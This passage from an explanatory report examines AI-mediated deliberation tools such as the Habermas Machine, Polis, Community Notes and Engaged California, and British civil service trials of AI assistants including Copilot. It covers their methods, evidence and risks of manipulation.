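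Forgetting how to format a table matters little, but losing the ability to forecast could matter a great deal. Analysts who stop making forecasts may lose the sense of what usually happens, which helps them recognise a strange forecast, and junior staff who never make forecasts may not acquire that sense. The people a ministry keeps in charge to catch the AI's errors would then become less able to do so.

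The ministry could measure any loss of forecasting skill by scoring a few forecasts that its analysts make each month without AI. Falling scores might only mean that the questions had become harder, so a comparison group would need to forecast the same events without regular AI help. These monthly forecasts would also give the analysts practice, which might prevent some of the loss the ministry is trying to measure.

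## The Habermas Machine and AI mediation of disagreement

Two ministers who accept the same AI forecast may still disagree about what to do, because they want different things. A mediator can sometimes help by finding wording that both will accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models to find such wording for small groups of citizens. They named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that political decisions should rest on free and reasoned public discussion.

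### How the system works

In the procedure that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe, a group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
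3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.

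Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to one another.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing whether companies should need a licence to train the largest AI models. Draft A would require a licence for every large model, draft B only for companies whose earlier models had failed a safety test, and draft C for nobody. The second model predicts these rankings:

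| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Chloe | B | A | C |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Ben and Chloe prefer B to A, and Ana and Chloe prefer B to C, so B wins both contests by two to one. The method also prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Ben might then object that officials could fail any company they disliked, and a revised draft might have an independent laboratory run the test.

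The result depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that Chloe would prefer A to B, A would beat both others. Participants can correct such a mistake with their own rankings only if B is still among the statements they see.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom came from an online research platform. In one experiment, 75 groups had an extra member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. These mediators were amateurs, and professionals might have done better. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more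 informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the AI's and humans' statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they saw it last, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms, which suggests that the second round improves the wording.

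To see whether opinions moved closer together, the researchers asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They scored each group by the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Across three experiments with 1,692 people, the score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

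Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. This doesn't show that AI mediation works better than conversation, because those groups didn't talk either. Opinions seemed to converge similarly when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the quality of a proposal may matter more than who writes it.

Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average, and their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements. Criticism raised that weight to 36 per cent in the revised statements, slightly more than the minorities' share of the group. Yet majorities grew in about 30 per cent of discussions and minorities in only 20 to 26 per cent, so a minority could see its concerns in the final text and still lose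 supporters.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. On five questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
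|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. If the assembly had been making policy, the changes on asylum and national pride would have turned a minority into a majority. It therefore matters a great deal whether good arguments or the mediator caused those changes.

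### From the laboratory to politics

None of these groups made a binding decision. Participants restated their positions straight after the discussion, so we don't know whether their new views lasted. They also took part as private individuals, whereas a real argument about AI policy would involve companies, unions and campaign groups with positions to defend.

An organised group could coach its supporters to exaggerate. In the example, Ana could pretend to dislike B even more than C. The model would then predict that C beats B, while B still beats A and A still beats C. B's clear victory would become a three-way tie, giving Ana's favourite a chance. The system's designers accept in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that some people might learn to manipulate it, and that nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences.

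Other projects have moved closer to real use. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 project that used AI to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is a much harder subject than the British minimum wage, though peacebuilders are probably more willing to compromise than their governments. Make.org, which runs large online consultations, has built a platform called Sensemaking that finds points of consensus and controversy in citizens' debates, according to *Eighteen months in, Democratic Commons charts a path for bias-aware AI*. Stanford University has an online platform whose automated moderator manages the conversation instead of drafting a joint statement. Participants in one study rated its discussions about as highly as those with human moderators.

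*Habermolt* (2026) describes a rival system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The paper argues that AI has made the mediator faster but hasn't saved participants any time, since they still have to read, write and come back. Delegation would save that time, but it would also remove a check on the AI's predictions. With the Habermas Machine, a participant gives her own preference after the system predicts it, whereas an AI representative might make many decisions for her before she noticed a mistake.

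Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be a serious problem for an assembly on AI policy. If half the population were sceptical and sceptics accepted invitations half as often as everyone else, they would make up a third of the assembly. Organisers could correct this by inviting more sceptics, provided they asked about attitudes to AI beforehand.

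### Agreement on vague wording

People can agree on a sentence because each reads it differently. A group might unanimously support "reasonable safety standards for AI developers", with some members thinking of compulsory licences and others of voluntary tests. The disagreement would return as soon as an official tried to write the regulation.

Dong and colleagues tested whether vague wording wins support. They measured a policy's ambiguity by asking raters whether it would permit each of a set of realistic cases. If a share *x* of the raters think the policy permits a case, that case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when all the raters agree, 0.36 when nine out of ten agree, and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's ambiguity score is the average over all cases.

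They applied this measure to statements the Habermas Machine had written on eight topics, using only groups that had disagreed at the start. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed only slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity therefore seemed to weaken support without reducing opposition.

This is reassuring, but the raters were simulated by a language model. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the model's scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of real people. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped design the Habermas Machine. Even if vagueness doesn't increase support, a popular statement can still be vague. A government could use the same method as a check by asking participants how the agreed wording would apply to ten difficult cases before it treated the matter as settled.

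Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects more broadly that the system's design overvalues agreement. Democracies also need people to state their differences clearly so that voters can choose between them. The designers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. A statement can set out where the group agrees and where it disagrees, leaving the disagreement for a vote or a negotiation. This is a good answer in principle, but Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise endorsement, and a statement that sets out a painful disagreement may not be the one people most want to endorse.

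### Deliberation without conversation

Other critics think deliberation is valuable largely because people do it themselves. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens". Participants write opinions and rank statements, but never have to answer someone who disagrees with them. The critics add that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. They would rather strengthen parties, unions and social movements, where people can exert power together, than help isolated individuals agree on a statement.

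DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies and similar processes worldwide, and argues that they develop people's abilities as citizens as well as producing recommendations. If so, an AI that did most of the deliberating might give a government the recommendations without making citizens any better at reaching them. The previous section raised a similar concern about analysts who stop making forecasts.

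The designers reply that private contributions also have advantages, because nobody can dominate the discussion and people may be more honest when their neighbours can't judge them. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their minds. The designers accept that this format does little to build trust or empathy. They also suggest that a human mediator could edit the system's draft statements before showing them to the group.

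Having the group then meet in person to argue over the drafts would answer much of the objection. That wouldn't help with a consultation of 10,000 people, who could never all talk to one another, but the realistic alternative to AI mediation there is often a questionnaire, which involves even less deliberation. Losing conversation would be much more serious for a committee of 12 legislators who must work together again next month.

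### Who controls the mediator

Palomo Hernández also suggests that Google has an interest in building such a system, because a socially useful application makes AI more appealing to the public and so weakens the demand for regulation. Whatever the motive, an AI company that supplied the mediator for an assembly on AI regulation would be in a similar position to a company chairing a public inquiry into its own industry, which few governments would allow.

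A dishonest owner could choose the outcome by leaving out a draft, even if every prediction were accurate and every vote correctly counted. If the system in the example never wrote draft B, the compromise, A would beat C by two to one because Chloe prefers A to C. The group would then endorse licences for every large model.

Tessler and colleagues looked for accidental bias and, in the virtual assembly, found no significant link between how often the statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved towards it. This suggests that small, unintended leanings had little effect. But none of their experiments used a deliberately biased mediator.

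The best evidence of what a deliberately biased AI could do comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes texting with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

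| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, people also gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did.

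The AI seemed to be more persuasive because it supplied more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

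Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion in the long run, but an assembly that votes at the end of a session would vote while the effect was close to its strongest.

These results don't transfer directly to the Habermas Machine, which writes a short statement from participants' opinions and doesn't argue with anyone. They apply better to additions its designers propose, such as an AI expert that answers participants' questions or a coach that helps them express their views. The designers warn that one-to-one coaching increases the risk of manipulation.

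### How participants could detect steering

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing participants the system's predictions of their rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Chloe could then see that the system had misjudged her. Checking these rankings would not reveal that a compromise had been left out, so participants should also be able to see all the drafts and add their own to the vote. If Chloe could write draft B herself, the owner would gain nothing by leaving it out.

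The organisers could also give the same opinions to a second mediator from another supplier. If the two sets of drafts differed greatly, the group would know where to look for bias, though not which set was biased. This check would fail if both suppliers wanted the same result, as two AI companies might on a question about regulating AI. A mediator run by a university or a public body would be a better comparison.

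A mediator's subtle bias would be hard to detect in any one group. Suppose an unbiased mediator's statements are equally likely to fall on either side of a group's middle opinion, while a biased mediator's statements fall on one particular side 65 per cent of the time. In 20 discussions, the biased mediator would produce about 13 statements on that side and 7 on the other, a split that an unbiased mediator would often produce by chance. In 200 independent discussions, the split would be about 130 to 70, which an unbiased mediator would almost never produce. An independent auditor therefore needs records from many groups, and the organisers should agree before the process starts to publish them.

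As a group grows, it becomes harder to check whether a statement fairly represents its members' opinions. The designers propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. Participants could compare their table's statement with the one from the next stage and see where a point disappeared.

An AI expert or coach needs different precautions because people can't reliably tell when it is misleading them. Fact-checkers could review the full record of its conversations before the final vote. The organisers could also limit the length and speed of its messages, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters in the persuasion experiments.

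## Polis in Taiwan and Community Notes

In the Habermas Machine, language models write the statements, and participants have to trust that nobody has biased them. On Polis, an open-source website, participants write the statements themselves, and the software only identifies those that opposing groups already support. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a similar idea to decide which notes readers see beneath a misleading post. Both use bridging algorithms, which rank statements higher when people who usually disagree approve of them. These tools can help a large group see its own opinions more clearly, although they don't make individual users any cleverer.

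### How Polis finds agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how a conversation works. They include the software's makers.

1. An organiser asks an open question, such as how the government should regulate Uber.
2. Participants write short statements, each ideally making a single point. They can't reply to one another, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic.
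3. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote agree (+1), disagree (−1) or pass (0).
4. The software fills each person's missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which votes differ most, so people who vote alike end up close together.
5. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
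6. It ranks the statements by their support across all the groups.

Most people vote on only some of the statements, and the software fills the gaps with averages. This would place someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements too close to the centre of the map, so the software doubles their distance from it. Newer versions also favour new statements, which would otherwise collect few votes. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is 81 times as likely to be shown next as one with a great many, and a statement with 15 votes is still four times as likely.

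To rank a statement, the software estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree with it, then multiplies these chances together. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and three statements about licences for AI companies:

| Statement | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.33 | 35% |
| B | 62% | 60% | 61% | 0.37 | 60% |
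| C | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.45 | 50% |

A has higher average support than B, but B has the higher product because A's popularity in the first group doesn't make up for its weakness in the second. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different bridging rule, which ranks each statement by its lowest support in any group. That rule would put B first, although C has a higher average and a higher product. The choice between the two rules is partly political, since it depends on how much extra support in one group should make up for less in another.

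Under either rule, a group of 50 counts as much as a group of 5,000. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well by uniting against it. This protects minorities, but an organised campaign could exploit it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants coordinate their votes and the software treats them as a third group. If they all opposed a statement that 80 per cent of each of the other two groups supports, its score would fall from 0.64 to about 0.006. If they all backed a statement that only half of each of those groups supports, it would score about 0.25 and rank far above the first. Moderators can remove abusive statements, but they can't easily tell a coordinated vote from a sincere one.

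### The Uber consultation

Polis had its first large test in national policy in Taiwan. After the 2014 Sunflower Movement protests, a network of civic programmers called g0v helped create vTaiwan, a process in which people discuss an issue online and then in person before the government drafts a law. The Computational Democracy Project dates the first test, which was about Uber, to August 2015.

The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider mix of people. The survey ran for four weeks, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers also excluded people who had voted fewer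 than seven times, which left 1,238 participants.

These people formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both groups thought that safety came first, that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. Nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport as a whole. The wording of a statement could greatly affect how people responded. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues think a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such subtleties. They are probably right, though nobody ran a poll or interviews alongside the consultation for comparison.

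The two groups are also a simplification. The main direction on the map accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* summarises a 2016 account in which four groups merged into two within days. People may have moved closer together, or the software may have had more votes to work with. *Sorting a Public?*, which analysed daily data from the same consultation, warns that the algorithm's influence is difficult to separate from that of the website's design, its users and the issue itself.

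Agreement about insurance did not settle what kind of business Uber was. That question had divided participants in the 2015 consultation, where Uber's supporters felt that ride-sharing did not belong in the same category as taxis. The company left Taiwan and returned in April 2017, according to *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* (Toh, 2017). In 2019, more than three and a half years after the consultation, the transport ministry was still insisting that Uber operate as a rental car company or become a taxi company, and the two sides had failed to resolve their differences (Taipei Times, 2019). Polis had narrowed the dispute, but the ministry still had to choose between the sides on the remaining issues.

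### Why vTaiwan lost influence

vTaiwan depended on the government's willingness to use it. Officials could refuse to discuss an issue there, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*. The process also had several demanding stages, which gave an advantage to educated people who were comfortable with technology, and it came to deal mainly with digital policy.

Meanwhile, the government began running parts of the method itself. Polis became part of Join, an official platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe. In an interview published by archive.tw (2020), Audrey Tang, a programmer and Sunflower activist who had become digital minister, described an internal government network inspired by vTaiwan. It was run mainly by career civil servants and had handled 60 cases. This probably weakened vTaiwan even as its ideas spread, because civil servants who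 could run such a process themselves had less need for volunteers.

vTaiwan still exists, on a smaller scale. When it consulted people about AI regulation in December 2024, 104 voted on Polis and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). The software found five opinion groups among the voters, or about 21 people in each, so a few more votes could have changed a statement's rank. The people at the workshop had invited themselves. Bridging partly corrects for unequal turnout, because a small group counts as much as a large one, but it can't count a group whose members never took part.

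### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

Taiwan tried a different format on 23 March 2024, when 450 citizens from around the country met in an online assembly on using AI to promote information integrity. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* lists Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab among the organisers. Participants discussed four areas of policy towards large online platforms, including stronger self-regulation. Taiwan was then struggling with scams, including advertisements that impersonated real people.

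Forty-seven days later, the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package requiring advertising platforms to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines and even suspension, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Taiwan Today reported that the legislature passed the fraud prevention bill on 12 July. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* reports that the ministry named four foreign companies subject to the law in September and then proposed rules on checking advertisers' identities.

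Tang, who was still digital minister when the assembly met, says that the government turned the assembly's ideas into law, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 per cent within a year of the law taking effect. If both claims are right, this is the strongest example of public deliberation changing how a government regulates technology companies.

But the government already wanted to act. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) says the government shifted its priority towards fraud in 2022. In May 2023, ten months before the assembly, the legislature increased the penalties for fraud using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes*, 2023). The 2024 laws passed without much debate, according to Taipei Times (2024), so few legislators needed persuading. The assembly may have given ministers more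 confidence to impose duties on powerful foreign companies, but it probably didn't create the will to legislate.

The 94 per cent figure comes from Tang and covers one kind of advertisement, so it could be accurate even if fraudsters had moved to other kinds or to private messages. In December 2025 the legislature was still urging the ministry to supervise advertising platforms more strictly (Taipei Times, 2025).

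### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Taiwanese officials could decide what to do with the results of a consultation, but on X the algorithm's result takes effect directly. Users write notes that add context to a post, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple count would favour whichever political side had more raters. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the model under the programme's original name, instead predicts each rating with this equation:

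predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of a particular rater.
- *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness, whatever the rater's viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

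The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to label a rater as left-wing or right-wing. Only *i*ₙ determines what happens to a note. If *i*ₙ is 0.40 or more, the note appears beneath the post. If it is −0.08 or less, the note counts as unhelpful. Between those values, the note needs more ratings and readers don't see it.

Suppose 90 raters from one camp and 10 from the other judge two notes. We can put the camps at +1 and −1, set μ at 0.2, assume equally lenient raters and count each helpful rating as 1 and each unhelpful one as 0:

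| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the larger camp | 90% | 70% |
| Found helpful by the smaller camp | 10% | 70% |
| Found helpful by all raters | 82% | 70% |
| Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.4 | 0 |
| General helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Note 1 would easily win a simple vote, but readers would see only Note 2. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as a requirement for high predicted ratings from both camps. The threshold is less strict in this simplified version. A note with 95 per cent support in one camp and 35 per cent in the other would score 0.45 and appear, while one with 62 and 60 per cent would score 0.41. Polis would rank them the other way round. The Community Notes equation stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it penalises uneven support less than Polis does.

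### Delay, accuracy and organised rating

The algorithm also penalises large values to limit the influence of a few ratings. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 for general helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint. When only one camp has rated a note, the algorithm therefore attributes most of its approval to viewpoint. If 90 per cent of that camp find the note helpful, *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ together have to account for 0.7 in the example above. The split with the lowest total penalty is 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.58 for viewpoint. Even an excellent note then stays hidden until enough members of the other camp rate it, which may never happen.

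This caution limits what notes can do about false posts, which spread fastest when they are new. *Birdwatch* presents the system as a way to reduce the spread of misinformation, but if a post gets 80 per cent of its shares before a note appears, and the note halves the rest, total shares fall by only 10 per cent. AI could write notes sooner and in much greater numbers, but they would still have to wait for human raters from both camps, and the extra notes might leave each with fewer ratings.

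The equation does not check notes against the facts. A false note can pass if both camps share the mistaken belief, and a true note may fail if it embarrasses one camp. Researchers who want to measure accuracy need fact-checkers to judge hidden notes as well as visible ones, because a system that displays only accurate notes could still be withholding most of the accurate notes people wrote.

X also still uses a one-dimensional viewpoint scale, though *Two Fault Lines* reports that X expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. A single scale may work badly for AI policy. If it mostly measures left against right, a note could win approval from both left and right while people who build AI systems and people who fear losing their jobs to AI still disagreed about it.

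Outsiders can check X's system, which is one thing critics could demand of an AI mediator. X publishes the code and the ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the status of 99.7 per cent of notes. An owner who quietly changed the results of the published algorithm would therefore risk discovery. But reproducing the calculations doesn't show whether the raters acted independently. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X has added defences against coordinated rating, including a waiting period to gather more ratings for notes that have provisionally passed. These defences may make manipulation harder, but the waiting period adds further delay.

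### Engaged California

California has since built a state programme for online deliberation, Engaged California. It began with the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and invited more than 3,000 affected residents to take part. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 options. Residents cast 3,977 votes on these, about 209 per option. Burying power lines had the highest average support, at 92 per cent, followed by better water systems for firefighting, at 87 per cent. Residents from the two main fire zones had the same top priorities.

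Carnegie Endowment (2025), a partner in the programme, says such input "translates directly into coordinated action". The evidence for this is mixed. Engaged California lists official responses to all five top priorities, but the response on power lines includes an order the governor signed in March 2025, months before the plan existed. Even without a vote, local officials would have worked on water, permits and emergency alerts after such a disaster. Stronger evidence would be an option that officials opposed until residents supported it.

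In May 2026 California opened a consultation on AI to every resident. A smaller group, chosen to reflect the workforce, was to discuss the ideas in live forums that summer (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026) report in *California wants to hear from you* that an executive order told state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable". That is a firmer commitment than vTaiwan had, though an agency can still decide that a finding isn't practicable.

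Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part, roughly one in 14,000 Californians. Staff used a language model to explore the comments and sort them for the final report, according to Government Technology. This saves a lot of reading but brings back a risk that Polis avoids by analysing only votes. If a model filed "ban new data centres" and "publish their water use" under the same theme, two opposed groups would look like one.

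The state published its report on 13 October 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. These priorities can help a government decide where to start, but they leave most of the hard choices open, such as which harms a company should pay for and who should judge whether a model is safe.

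A few weeks later, a panel of four experts made more specific proposals. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor had convened the panel after cyberattacks by AI agents. The panel recommended that officials be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system, that independent auditors test models, and that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The public's support for accountability may make these measures easier to defend, but legislators, who can introduce bills from 7 December, don't have to adopt them.

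## AI tools in the British civil service

California's staff used a language model to sort residents' comments on AI. British officials have a tool for the same job, as well as AI assistants for drafting, searching and taking notes. Several departments have tried to measure how much these tools help.

### The tools and their users

In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced Humphrey, a package of AI tools for civil servants. Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* describes Consult, Parlex, Lex, Minute and Redbox. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, develops the package. The table also covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and gives each tool's latest known status in 2026.

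| Tool | What officials use it for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Sorting responses to public consultations | In testing, with a wider rollout planned for 2027 |
| Parlex | Finding what parliamentarians have said about a subject | Over 700 active users |
| Lex | Searching laws and court cases | Live and open to the public |
| Minute | Transcribing and summarising meetings | Open-source, after a trial in local government |
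| Redbox | Drafting, summarising and brainstorming | Retired in 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Drafting, summarising and searching files | Widely available |

Most of these details come from the Incubator's own page, *Building better government*. The government's *Innovation and prototyping* adds that 400 people in 22 local authorities tried Minute.

Redbox had more than 6,000 users, but the Incubator dropped it once departments could buy Copilot or Google's Gemini. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) says the tool's developers had adapted it over two years for staff who handle sensitive material. A government can easily waste money building a general assistant that companies will soon sell more cheaply. It has a better reason to build something like Parlex, which has fewer commercial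 rivals.

Even the specialised tools depend on AI companies. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* reported, based on a freedom of information request, that Consult, Lex and Parlex used OpenAI's models. Using Consult for a consultation on AI regulation could therefore create the same conflict of interest as using an AI company's mediator.

AI use varies widely between departments. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, an aggregator's summary of the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, reports that 27 per cent of respondents thought AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 57 per cent at DSIT.

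### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 12 public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. In a survey near the end, 7,115 of them estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers used the midpoint of each band, and 60 minutes for the top one, to calculate an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

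The lowest band was zero, so nobody could report that Copilot had slowed them down. Counting the top band as only 60 minutes, on the other hand, may have understated the largest savings. Respondents were also probably keener on Copilot than the people who didn't reply. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes.

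Ministers nevertheless told Parliament that the experiment had "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025). The Government Digital Service was more cautious in its report. It could not tell how people had spent the time they saved, though many said they did more strategic work. Policy staff found that Copilot handled nuance and sources with conflicting opinions poorly, which is a serious limitation if it is meant to help officials judge options.

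### What the Department for Business and Trade found

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, also ran its own study with its 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used its output, and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all.

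The department used these answers to adjust the savings. Suppose someone spent half an hour using Copilot to make a picture that would have taken two hours by hand, an apparent saving of an hour and a half. If they threw the picture away, or would never have made one without Copilot, the department counted a loss of half an hour instead.

| Task | Average hours saved | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
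| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment may be too harsh, because it treats all extra work as worthless. Meeting notes could be very useful even if nobody would otherwise have taken them. But without the adjustment, staff could appear to save hours by producing things nobody needed.

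The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An assessor scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
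| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Each figure comes from only two or three people, so one slow reader or one Excel expert could account for much of any difference. Still, the results give a reason to be cautious about self-reports. People in the diary study thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those the department observed were slower with it and made more mistakes.

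### Why the two studies sent different messages

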